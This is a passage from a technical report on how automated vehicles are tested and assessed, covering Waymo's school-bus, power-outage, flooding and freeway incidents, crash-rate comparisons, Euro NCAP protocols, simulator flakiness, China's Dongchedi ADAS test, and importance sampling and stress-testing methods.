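In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix therefore did not end the violations, but their rate may still have fallen. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA then had almost a year to find further cases, while the fleet's mileage grew quickly. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency has not published the total number of incidents, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

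The failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. The 24 violations by mid-January would mean one failure in 100 if the cars had met 2,400 stopped buses, but one in 10,000 if they had met 240,000. Cameras on the district's 519 buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, but comparing the two counts doesn't show how Waymo's cars perform relative to other drivers, because they make up a small share of Austin's traffic. The cameras also made the problem easier to notice in Austin. A district without them might have had the same fault on its streets and recorded almost no violations.

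### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Bloomberg, 2025).

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars already treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. Sometimes a car sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

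This can happen suddenly. As an invented example, suppose ten agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, almost every car gets a quick answer. If requests rise by two thirds, to 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait seven and a half minutes.

Testing one car at one dark traffic signal would have missed this problem, even with a thousand repetitions, because the car would have received its answer in half a minute. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes a related problem in which some robotaxis blocked others. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

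Waymo paused the service and brought the cars back to their depots in stages. Its remedy was to give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark signals more decisively, and to revise the confirmation checks and its emergency plans. The company did not say how many cars had stalled, so the 7,000 successful crossings do not give a failure rate. Fewer checks also carry a risk, since some of the cars' requests were presumably warranted.

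### Flooded roads and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected that the water might be impassable, but the car slowed and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads. As in some of the simulated failures in *Fail2Drive*, the sensors detected the hazard but the software made the wrong decision.

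On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This immediate remedy narrowed the ODD but left the driving software unchanged while Waymo worked on a permanent fix. It is quick and probably effective against a forecast storm, but it offers less protection against flooding that can't be forecast, such as from a burst water main.

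Freeway construction zones have been a more persistent problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo lists two groups of events:

- In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs that they had not recognised, into construction zones planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet learned of closures and responded to them.
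- In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones of a closed lane on 18 May and entered lanes with active construction. The software had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The new version recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. The problem apparently continued, and Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports a further recall in November after cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. At that point Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways.

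Waymo has offered its public service in Phoenix since 2020, longer than in any other city. But until at least the end of 2024, its driverless cars there drove only on ordinary streets, not freeways. They encountered plenty of cones and closure signs over tens of millions of miles on those streets, but that experience did not carry over reliably to freeways in the same city. Automated vehicles can therefore meet new conditions when their service changes, as well as when they move to a new place.

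The Bay Area events also show how little an outsider can learn about causes. The recall report uses "and/or" to join two very different faults, avoiding another hazard (planning) and failing to see the construction zone (perception). It does not give the number of cars, out of the seven, that had each fault.

### Crash rates in five cities

These failures have to be weighed against a large amount of successful driving. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares its injury crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

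| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Waymo's highest rate is about 1.7 times its lowest, while the human benchmark is 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. If the software were narrowly fitted to Phoenix, its results elsewhere should be much worse, and there is no sign of that. Atlanta's figure is based on only about seven crashes, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles, but even the upper end is far below the human benchmark.

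*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found a lower crash rate than that of human drivers. It covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the reports that Waymo had to file and counted 64 crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Compared with human drivers, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin.

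The Austin result is too uncertain to show whether Waymo crashed more or less often than human drivers. Waymo had two crashes in a little over half a million miles, which is compatible with any underlying rate between about 0.4 and 13 per million miles. The human rate of 3.5 falls within that range. If Waymo had had no crashes over the same distance, a claim that it had eliminated crashes in Austin would have been equally unjustified.

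In San Francisco, much of the difference between the two studies comes from their crash rates for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles there, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. This is partly because Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police and adds them to its benchmark. Applying the same correction to the figures from Teoh and colleagues gives 1.33 / 0.68 = 1.96 for Phoenix, almost exactly Waymo's benchmark. For San Francisco it gives only 1.27 / 0.68 = 1.87, less than a third of Waymo's.

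The rest probably comes from geography. The study used human crashes from the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and dense districts tend to have more crashes. Waymo's method is arguably fairer, since it compares drivers on similar streets, but it makes the 90% reduction depend heavily on a modelled benchmark. On the institute's figures, the reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco was about 76%, which is still large.

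Both sets of figures miss most of the failures described above, because a crash rate doesn't count a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone or one that blocks a street for ten minutes. Neither comparison includes freeways. Empty cars also lower the injury count somewhat, since they have no occupants who could be injured. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty.

The table also reflects Waymo's methods as a whole, and only indirectly any one software release. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. Austin's total was only 10.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so about half of its miles date from the first six months of 2026. Over the years, the company has retrained the software, changed its maps and restricted the cars where it saw problems. Its success in Austin and Atlanta is good evidence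 that this whole process transfers to new cities, but much weaker evidence that a release left unchanged after Phoenix would have done as well there without that work.

Before a release, Waymo checks each new configuration against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the way the company operates it. Waymo then makes a structured argument for safety, called a safety case, and later uses crash rates to check whether this process works. Success in each city gives some reason to trust the process in the next, but less if the next city has conditions that the earlier ones lacked. None of Waymo's five cities has much snow, for example. Teoh and colleagues likewise warn that their results may not apply to future locations or to other companies.

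### Why one city's rate need not hold in another

Even software that never changes can have different failure rates in two cities, simply because the cities contain different mixtures of easy and hard situations. This is distribution shift in its simplest form. If *p* is the share of crossings with dark signals, *a* the failure rate at ordinary crossings and *b* the rate at dark ones, then:

overall failure rate = (1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × *b*

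Suppose the software fails once in a million ordinary crossings and once in a thousand dark ones.

| Share of crossings that are dark | Failures at ordinary crossings | Failures at dark crossings | Total per million crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 10 | about 11 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 50 | about 51 |
| 30%, as in a large power cut | 0.70 | 300 | about 301 |

The cars run identical software in both cities and fail at the same rate at each kind of crossing, but the second city has almost five times as many failures as the first. Someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that the cars had got worse or had adapted to the first city.

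If the operator records each kind of crossing separately, it can predict total failures in a new city from that city's mix of crossings. But an imprecise estimate for the rare condition makes the prediction imprecise. A million crossings in the first city include 10,000 dark ones, with ten failures on average. Ten observed failures are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand, so the forecast for the second city ranges from about 25 to 93 failures per million. For a condition that the first city never had, such as heavy snow, the operator has no *b* to put into the formula.

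The formula also assumes that *b* stays the same as *p* grows, but in San Francisco it almost certainly did not. As more signals went dark, more cars needed an answer from remote assistance, and each had to wait longer for it. The last row of the table would then be too optimistic, even if the first two were right.

### What a failure in a new place can prove

A car that fails somewhere new may have fitted itself to the old place, but several other explanations would produce the same record. The new place may have more hard situations, as in the crossing example. Better cameras there may record failures that went unnoticed elsewhere. Or the software may have changed at about the same time, as it did with the school buses. Without the date of the August release, those failures would have looked like those of a car from Phoenix and San Francisco that had never learned about buses in Texas.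 Atlanta's public schools recorded six similar violations, which also fits a fault in the release better than a peculiarity of Austin.

None of these cases is known to involve a vehicle that changed its own driving behaviour while in use, so they neither confirm nor refute Knauss and colleagues' concern about such vehicles. They support the broader worry that experience in one setting may not carry over to another, though some do so only weakly.

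The missing comparison would test whether the software update or something about Austin caused the failures. Waymo has the recordings and both versions of the software, so it could replay the Austin school bus encounters in simulation with the releases from before and after August 2025, then run both releases on similar encounters from other cities. The update would be the cause if only the newer release failed and it failed in every city, whereas something about Austin would be the cause if both releases failed there and neither failed elsewhere. Outside researchers have neither the recordings nor the software, and the public reports give too little detail to reconstruct the encounters.

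## What do simple, repeatable test scenarios miss?

Waymo's four-hour session with borrowed school buses in Austin was a one-off, but most track tests follow a written protocol so that another laboratory can repeat them with another car and compare the results. A detailed example is the *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for buyers in Europe. It covers automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, which assist the driver rather than fully automate driving. The limits of such tests also apply to an ADS, and some matter more for an ADS than for driver assistance.

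### One pedestrian test, step by step

In one scenario, an adult pedestrian walks into the road from the near side. A daytime run goes roughly as follows:

1. The laboratory beds in the brakes and tyres of a new car, either with a set series of stops and turns or, if the manufacturer asks, by driving up to 100 km on ordinary roads to "calibrate" the sensors.
2. Staff check the conditions. The track must be dry, with a grip of at least 0.9, and the air between 5 and 40 °C. The car may not drive into the sun, and nothing that could confuse its sensors may stand within 5 m of its path.
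3. Robots steer the car and hold its speed. Until the braking system reacts, the car has to stay within 5 cm of its line and no more than 1 km/h above the set speed.
4. A platform moves a dummy across the road at 5 km/h. The dummy starts about 4 m from the point where the car would hit it if nothing braked.
5. The run ends when the car stops, hits the dummy or no longer has it in its path. The score depends on the speed at impact, and a car that avoids contact gets full marks.

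The narrow tolerances keep the tests fair. A car that approaches at 63 km/h needs about 10% more distance to stop than one at 60 km/h, which could change the result. The tolerances also let buyers compare cars tested by different laboratories. In type approval, repeatability also matters for legal certainty, because manufacturers need to know in advance what a car must do, and an authority that refuses a certificate needs a result that a second laboratory would confirm.

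### Too many combinations to test

A protocol can cover only a few situations. Before 2026, Euro NCAP's scenario with a braking car ahead had four cases, all at the same speed. Palao, Schram and colleagues, in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, describe its expansion to 11 speeds and seven impact locations, or up to 77 combinations. Testing every possible situation would still be impractical. Five conditions, such as the light or the speed of the car ahead, with ten values each would produce 100,000 combinations. At 50 runs a day, running each once would take 2,000 days.

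Testers therefore assume that a car which passes at some points will also pass at the points between them. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined two versions of this assumption. They call a driving system "rational" if passing a hard test means that it also passes easier ones. It has "determinacy" if completing a manoeuvre from the start means that it can also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight open driving systems they tested lacked these properties. Such a system may stop successfully at 60 km/h but fail to do so at 50 km/h.

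### Road users that do not react

A pedestrian dummy on rails keeps moving whatever the car does, but a real pedestrian might stop, run or step back. This matters little for emergency braking, because a pedestrian has hardly any time to react in the last second before a crash. An ADS, however, constantly has to negotiate with other people over who goes first, and a test with this dummy cannot show whether it does that well.

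Scripted road users can make a test too hard or too easy. Li and colleagues point out that some test methods make another vehicle cut in so abruptly that no car could avoid a crash, and then count the crash against the software. They also describe a test that is too easy because the car can drive through a green light without changing its speed, so even a reckless driver would pass.

### Fitting the car to the test

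When a test is public and never changes, engineers can tune a car to it. Palao and colleagues give this as a main reason for changing the protocols. In exploratory tests, Euro NCAP's laboratories made small changes to standard scenes, such as adding a parked car or traffic cones beside the road. Some cars that had scored highly in the standard scenes braked much less effectively in the changed ones. The results are qualitative, and the more cluttered scenes may simply be harder, so it is unclear how much of the drop in performance came from tuning.

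Repeated retraining and learning in use can fit a car to a test in the same way, even if no one intends to cheat. The protocol lets a laboratory make up to ten low-speed runs before scoring begins, to check that the system works. In the invented grip example, the car failed its first three dry runs and passed every one after that. Such a car could learn to pass during ten check runs on a dry track, before scoring began.

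### What ten passes in ten prove

Suppose that a car passes each run with the same probability *p*, and that no run affects another. The chance of *n* passes in a row is then *pⁿ*. At 95% confidence, the lowest pass rate still compatible with such a streak is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

lowest compatible pass rate = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Passes in a row | Pass rate supported at 95% confidence |
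|---|---|
| 1 | above 5% |
| 3 | above 37% |
| 10 | above 74% |
| 59 | above 95% |
| 299 | above 99% |

A car that passes a test only 74% of the time would still pass ten times in a row in about one of every 20 ten-run series. A single pass therefore proves almost nothing about reliability unless there is some other reason to believe the outcome hardly varies.

Scoring rules can hide some of the variation. If a car does worse than its manufacturer predicted in one of Euro NCAP's standard checks, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car passes if both succeed. A car that succeeds in 80% of runs would pass such a check 93% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8²).

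ASEAN NCAP's *IVASA Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving* (2026) has a more questionable rule for tests on public roads in Southeast Asia. Testers score each encounter with a given condition separately, drop the lowest 10% of the scores and average the rest. A car that handled 18 of 20 encounters perfectly and failed the other two would get a perfect average, even though the two failures matter most for safety. Separate penalties might still apply.

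The calculation in the table is not valid if the car learns between runs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes tests whose results vary by chance from tests whose results vary because something inside the system has changed. Only the first kind fits the assumption of independent, identical runs. The car in the grip example has no single pass rate on the dry track, because it is certain to fail at first and to pass later. A tester who saw only runs 4 to 13 would record ten passes out of ten, but the same car would crash on a wet road.

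To check for such drift, the paper suggests the turning point test, which counts the peaks and troughs in a series of results. If ten stopping distances vary only by chance, about five of the eight middle values will be higher than both neighbours or lower than both. In the grip example there would be none, because the planned distance shrinks every time. The paper's remedy is to restore the same internal state before each run, which again means testing the car as it left the factory.

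### Simulators that disagree with themselves

Repeated runs of the same simulated test can end differently, even though a simulator has no weather or tyre wear. Bulat and colleagues got two different outcomes from five runs with the same settings. Software engineers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail when nothing has changed. In 2024, Amini and colleagues examined how flaky simulators affect tests of driving systems, and later work still treats flakiness as a problem.

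Estimates of test flakiness vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests are flaky, depending on how failure is defined. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a more recent study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, for reasons including bugs and the rendering engine.

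*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several sources of variation for a simulated robot, including rounding in the calculations, the order in which the computer handles events, and changes in the neural network's response time. The differences are tiny, but in a closed loop they can grow until one run ends in a collision and another does not.

To find out what a flaky result means, a tester has to separate three sources of variation:

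| Source | Example | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Rounding differs between runs | Replay identical steering and braking commands without the driving software |
| Scenario | The pedestrian sets off at a random moment | Fix the random values and run it again |
| Driving software | The network responds late, or has learned something | Give it the same recorded sensor data twice, from the same saved state |

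*SensoDat* (2024) points out that a flaky failure need not mean that the system under test has a fault. The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests, which is reasonable when building a clean dataset but risky in a safety assessment. This is because a tiny disturbance is most likely to change the result when the car only just passes or only just fails, and in those situations a real car would have the least margin for error.

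Another approach is to run each test in two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method called digital siblings, which gives priority to tests where both simulators agree. Agreement makes an accidental result less likely, but if both simulators leave out glare, both will miss the failures it causes.

### Thirty-six cars, one attempt each

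A Chinese test from July 2025 shows what single runs can and cannot establish. Dongchedi, a car information platform, tested driver-assistance systems in 36 models on a closed highway. The six scenarios included a stopped car that appeared when the vehicle ahead changed lanes, a truck sticking out into the lane beside roadworks at night, and a boar running across the road, according to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025). *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports that each car had one attempt per scenario.

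*Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (ChinaEVHome, 2025) reports that the cars passed 44 of 183 highway runs (24%). In nine urban scenarios, 26 cars passed 103 of 233 runs (44%). There would have been 216 highway runs if every car had done all six scenarios, but some cars dropped out because of damage, and Dongchedi entered only the best car of each brand in some of the harder scenarios. The "216 crashes" in headlines about the test are therefore impossible.

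The totals are good evidence that these systems, as a group, handled such situations badly, but much weaker evidence about any one model. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X did best, each passing five of six scenarios, but they failed different ones. The Model X drove into a marked construction zone that the Model 3 avoided, and was the only car to avoid the boar. Aito's M7 passed the roadworks scenario with the truck, while the more expensive M9 failed it. Electrek suspects that some systems happened to perform unusually well or badly that day, and that a repeat could reverse the results. Different software versions could also explain the differences, and one run per car is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

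Even if the six scenarios were interchangeable, passing five of them would be consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from 36% to over 99%, and passing three with a rate from 12% to 88%. These ranges overlap too much to rank two such cars from this test.

Most of the reported complaints about the method came from bloggers and other critics, not manufacturers. They objected that approach speeds and following distances differed between car models, that someone had interfered in some runs or blocked sensors, and that some scenarios were too extreme. The first complaint would be serious if true, because a car at 120 km/h needs 44% more distance to brake than one at 100 km/h. Dongchedi maintained that conditions were standardised and that the results applied only to the scenarios tested. KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests* reports that it also accused people of misusing its videos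 to spread false claims.

Manufacturers were more guarded. Luo reports that the Huawei-backed alliance behind Aito acknowledged the test but declined to comment on it, and that a Tesla vice-president said rankings were not the focus. An executive of Voyah, which had not taken part, thought the test had exposed industry-wide weaknesses and called for mandatory national standards.

According to LatestLY's *Tesla’s Vision-Based Self-Driving Scores 5/6 in ADAS Tests*, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that Tesla was working towards six out of six with data from simulations and test tracks. If a later Tesla passes all six tests, its driving may have improved in general or mainly in those six situations. Repeating the boar test with a deer would help to tell which.

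### How Euro NCAP varies its tests

Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has varied the conditions around its standard tests. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives exact measurements for each variation. In the pedestrian scenario, for example, the laboratory can:

- start the dummy 25% closer to the point of impact
- make it walk at 8 km/h instead of 5
- place a bin, a lamp post or two parked bicycles just before its path
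- at night, stop a car with its headlights on in the opposite lane

If the dummy starts 1 m closer to the car's path, the car has about 0.7 seconds less to respond once the dummy moves. At 60 km/h, the car covers about 12 m in that time. In another variation, a person takes over from the steering robot four seconds before the expected crash and steers as a distracted driver might.

Manufacturers have to predict how their car will perform at each point of a grid of speeds and impact locations. Euro NCAP then tests randomly chosen points, usually three from the standard range and two from a harder one in each scenario. If 10% of the predictions for a scenario were too optimistic, three random checks would find at least one of them only 27% of the time. But a manufacturer that claims good performance throughout faces about 130 checks per car, so widespread exaggeration would almost certainly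 be detected. Because nearly all the checks are at different points, they test how widely the braking works more than how reliably it works at any one point.

The programme makes other compromises. Euro NCAP allows a tolerance of 2 km/h because results differ between laboratories, so a car that touches the dummy at 1.9 km/h can still count as having stopped in time. For rain, sun glare and most other conditions that affect the sensors, it relies mainly on manufacturers' data, and Palao and colleagues concede that this part of the rating is not fully independent. The variations are worth only about 10% of the points, so a car can fail them and still get a good rating. They are also public, so a manufacturer can prepare for each one. Doing so takes more work than tuning a car to a single test point, and is more likely to produce a car that copes with objects such as bins and bicycles in general.

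### What fixed tests are still good for

A fixed test is good for catching regressions, which are features that worked before a software change and no longer do. If Waymo had run a standard scenario with a waiting car and a stopped school bus before every release, it might have found the August 2025 fault before Austin's cameras recorded it.

Fixed tests also set a minimum standard. A car that hits a dummy in good light on a dry, empty track has a problem, however well it drives elsewhere, so a buyer usually learns more from a failure than from a pass. A published minimum also gives manufacturers a clear target. When the 2026 Tesla Model Y passed four new driver-assistance tests, including one for pedestrian emergency braking, the head of NHTSA said he hoped many more manufacturers would build cars that could pass them.

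In Euro NCAP's research, Palao and colleagues found that cars that did well in the standard scenarios generally still did well when speeds and impact locations changed moderately. Performance fell mainly when the cars had less time to react or when the laboratories added further variations.

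## How can complex, less predictable scenarios be built and scored?

Euro NCAP writes its variations by hand and publishes them. Computers can produce far more varied scenarios, either by drawing them from recorded traffic or by searching for situations where a particular car fails. Testers can estimate a failure rate from scenarios drawn from traffic, but not from a search, which only finds examples of failures.

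### One cut-in at three levels of detail

A cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead, is a common test. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, distinguish three levels at which a tester can describe such a scenario:

- A functional scenario is a description in words: a slower car cuts in ahead of the automated vehicle on a highway.
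- A logical scenario gives ranges, and sometimes how likely each value is. The automated vehicle might drive at 20 to 35 m/s, with the other car 0 to 15 m/s slower and 5 to 50 m ahead.
- A concrete scenario fixes every value, for example 30 m/s, 5 m/s slower and 12 m ahead.

Only a concrete scenario can be run, and small changes to its values can turn an easy test into an impossible one. If the automated vehicle takes half a second to react and the other car holds its speed, the braking it needs is:

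required braking = *c*² / (2 × (*gap* − 0.5*c*))

Here *c* is the closing speed, the difference between the two cars' speeds.

| Gap | Closing speed | Required braking | Difficulty on a dry road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 5 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | Easy |
| 12 m | 5 m/s | 1.3 m/s² | Easy |
| 12 m | 9 m/s | 5.4 m/s² | Hard braking |
| 12 m | 15 m/s | 25 m/s² | Impossible by braking |

Testers can make a scenario more complex by adding to it. Zhong, Tang and colleagues use a model with five layers: the road itself, signs and signals, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, and weather and light. Our cut-in could therefore happen in rain at dusk, where a lane is closed.

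Ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion concrete scenarios. At 47 seconds per run, the average in a simulated truck test described below, one computer would need about 15,000 years to run them all. Even this estimate assumes the other cars follow a fixed course. In one experiment in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), each of the eight nearest cars could choose among 33 actions every tenth of a second, which gives about 1.4 trillion combinations for a single step.

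### Drawing scenarios from recorded traffic

The simplest way to choose among so many scenarios is to draw them at random, in proportion to how often they occur on the road. Testers need a database of ordinary driving to do this. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) used recordings from two University of Michigan projects, limited to highway driving at 20 to 40 m/s in daylight on dry roads. This left 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes.

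They used these to calculate how often drivers brake, accelerate or change lanes for a given arrangement of nearby cars. Every simulated car then draws its next move from these frequencies once a second. A cut-in happens when a neighbouring car draws a lane change, so nobody has to script it.

Random sampling gives an unbiased failure rate for the simulated traffic, but it wastes almost all of its runs on uneventful driving. Feng, Yan and colleagues tested two vehicles in 2,000 km of simulated driving. Neither crashed, and no car cut in less than 1.5 seconds ahead of them. At 30 m/s that is a gap of 45 m. Drivers on busy highways routinely cut in that close, so the simulated traffic was probably calmer than real traffic. Fourteen thousand lane changes are also a small sample for estimating how often drivers cut in at every combination of gap and speed.

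### Counting rare failures with importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test and then corrects for this when calculating the failure rate. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a run *x* in ordinary traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the harder test traffic. For *n* runs drawn from the harder traffic:

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × sum of [*I*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)]

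*I*(*x*) is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio *p*/*q* is the run's weight. If the test makes a certain kind of crash 1,000 times as common as it is on the road, each such crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

To see how many runs this saves, suppose the vehicle fails once in 10,000 ordinary runs. If failures occur with probability *f*, a plain count over *n* runs has a relative standard error of √((1 − *f*)/(*nf*)). An error of 10% requires *n* = 100 × (1 − *f*)/*f*, which is about a million runs. Now suppose harder traffic raises the failure probability to one in ten, and every failure has a weight of 0.001. The same formula gives 100 × 0.9/0.1 = 900 runs. About 90 of them would fail, and the estimate would be 90 × 0.001/900, or one in 10,000 again.

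This works well only if the harder traffic covers every way the vehicle can fail. Suppose a second kind of failure occurs once in 100,000 runs in both kinds of traffic, and so has a weight of 1. The estimate would still be right on average over many tests, but 99% of 900-run tests would miss this failure and give an estimate that is slightly too low. If the failure did occur in a test, that one run would add 1/900 to the estimate, making it about 11 times too high.

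Feng, Yan and colleagues reduced this risk by changing the traffic only at selected moments:

1. For each nearby car, look up how often drivers make each possible move in the recorded data.
2. Multiply this by the estimated chance that the move leads to a crash. The estimate comes from a simple stand-in model, because the tester usually doesn't know how the tested software behaves.
3. Choose the car with the highest result. Draw its next move from a mixture of the ordinary frequencies and the danger scores, and let all other cars drive normally.
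4. Multiply the weights of all the altered moves to get the weight of the run.

If ordinary frequencies make up half of the mixture, no single move can have a weight above 2. The method altered fewer than 2% of the moves made by cars near the tested vehicle. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide which car's move to alter and when. They trained it only on dangerous moments, because the others contain almost no information about crashes.

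The table shows how many runs each study needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Tested vehicle | Ordinary traffic | Harder traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, simulated, hand-written driving model | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500-fold |
| 2021, simulated, trained by reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000-fold |
| 2023, simulated on a two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
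| 2023, real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
| 2023, real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

The track tests used mixed reality, with a real Lincoln MKZ among virtual cars. The researchers could check their estimates against ordinary traffic only in simulation, because nobody can drive 25 million runs on a track. In simulation, the crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, overall and for each type of crash. The exact reductions are less certain. When Feng, Yan and colleagues repeated their 2021 tests with different settings, the average reduction ranged from about 240-fold to 390-fold for the first vehicle and from 15,000-fold to 62,000-fold for the second.

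The method can also go wrong without an obvious warning. Feng, Sun and colleagues found that one variant of their training produced a test that underestimated the vehicle's crash rate, even though the simulated traffic had caused more and more crashes during training, which looked like progress.

A more basic limitation is that the estimate depends on *p* being accurate. If close cut-ins are twice as common on real roads as in the recordings, the estimated rate of crashes from them will be half the true rate, however many runs the tester adds. Recordings from Michigan highways in dry daylight are also weak evidence about *p* for a rainy evening in another country.

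A vehicle that learns in use would face dangerous cut-ins far more often in the test than on the road, so it might learn to keep much longer gaps than it would after a year of normal driving. The weights correct for the unusual traffic but not for what the vehicle learned from it.

### Searching for dangerous scenarios

A developer who wants to fix faults may not need a failure rate and can use search-based testing instead. It starts with a batch of scenarios and scores each run by a measure of danger, such as time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). The program keeps the most dangerous scenarios, changes them slightly and runs them again. For the cut-in, it might reduce the gap or delay the lane change until the vehicle crashes.

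In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) used such a search to test the planning software of Apollo, the open-source system that also drove the Lincoln in the pedestrian tests described earlier. They combined changes between driving situations found in Apollo's code, such as from following a lane to turning at traffic lights, with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles. The search produced 20,635 test cases, of which 520 led to hazardous behaviour.

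Those 520 cases came from only 15 underlying causes. The researchers wrote patches for four of them, and the failures disappeared without apparent side effects. The number of distinct causes is therefore a more useful score than the number of crashes, since a search can produce hundreds of nearly identical crashes from one fault. The figure of 520 out of 20,635 is also not a failure rate, because the search was designed to keep returning to dangerous cases.

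Failures found by search are also specific to the software that was searched. If a new release passes all 520 cases, the developers may have removed the faults or only moved them to slightly different gaps and speeds. The old cases are useful as regression tests, but finding new faults requires a new search. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a version of the search that compares two systems and looks for failures that occur in one but not the other. Used on two releases of the same software, it could search directly for faults that an update introduced.

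### Looking for the most likely path to a crash

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a search that also takes into account how likely a failure is. It was first used on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a commercial truck planner from Torc Robotics, with a cut-in as the scenario:

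1. A learning program controls something uncertain, in this case the error in the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position.
2. At each time step, it chooses an error and receives log *p*(error) as its reward, so unlikely errors cost more.
3. A collision ends the run without a further penalty. If there is none, the program loses 5,000 points plus 1,000 for each metre by which the vehicles missed each other.
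4. The program adjusts its choices by reinforcement learning and tries again.

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among paths that end in a crash, the one with the highest total is the most likely. The researchers compared AST with random sampling and with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. They repeatedly retrained the diffusion model on the most dangerous 30% of its runs.

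| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0 | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
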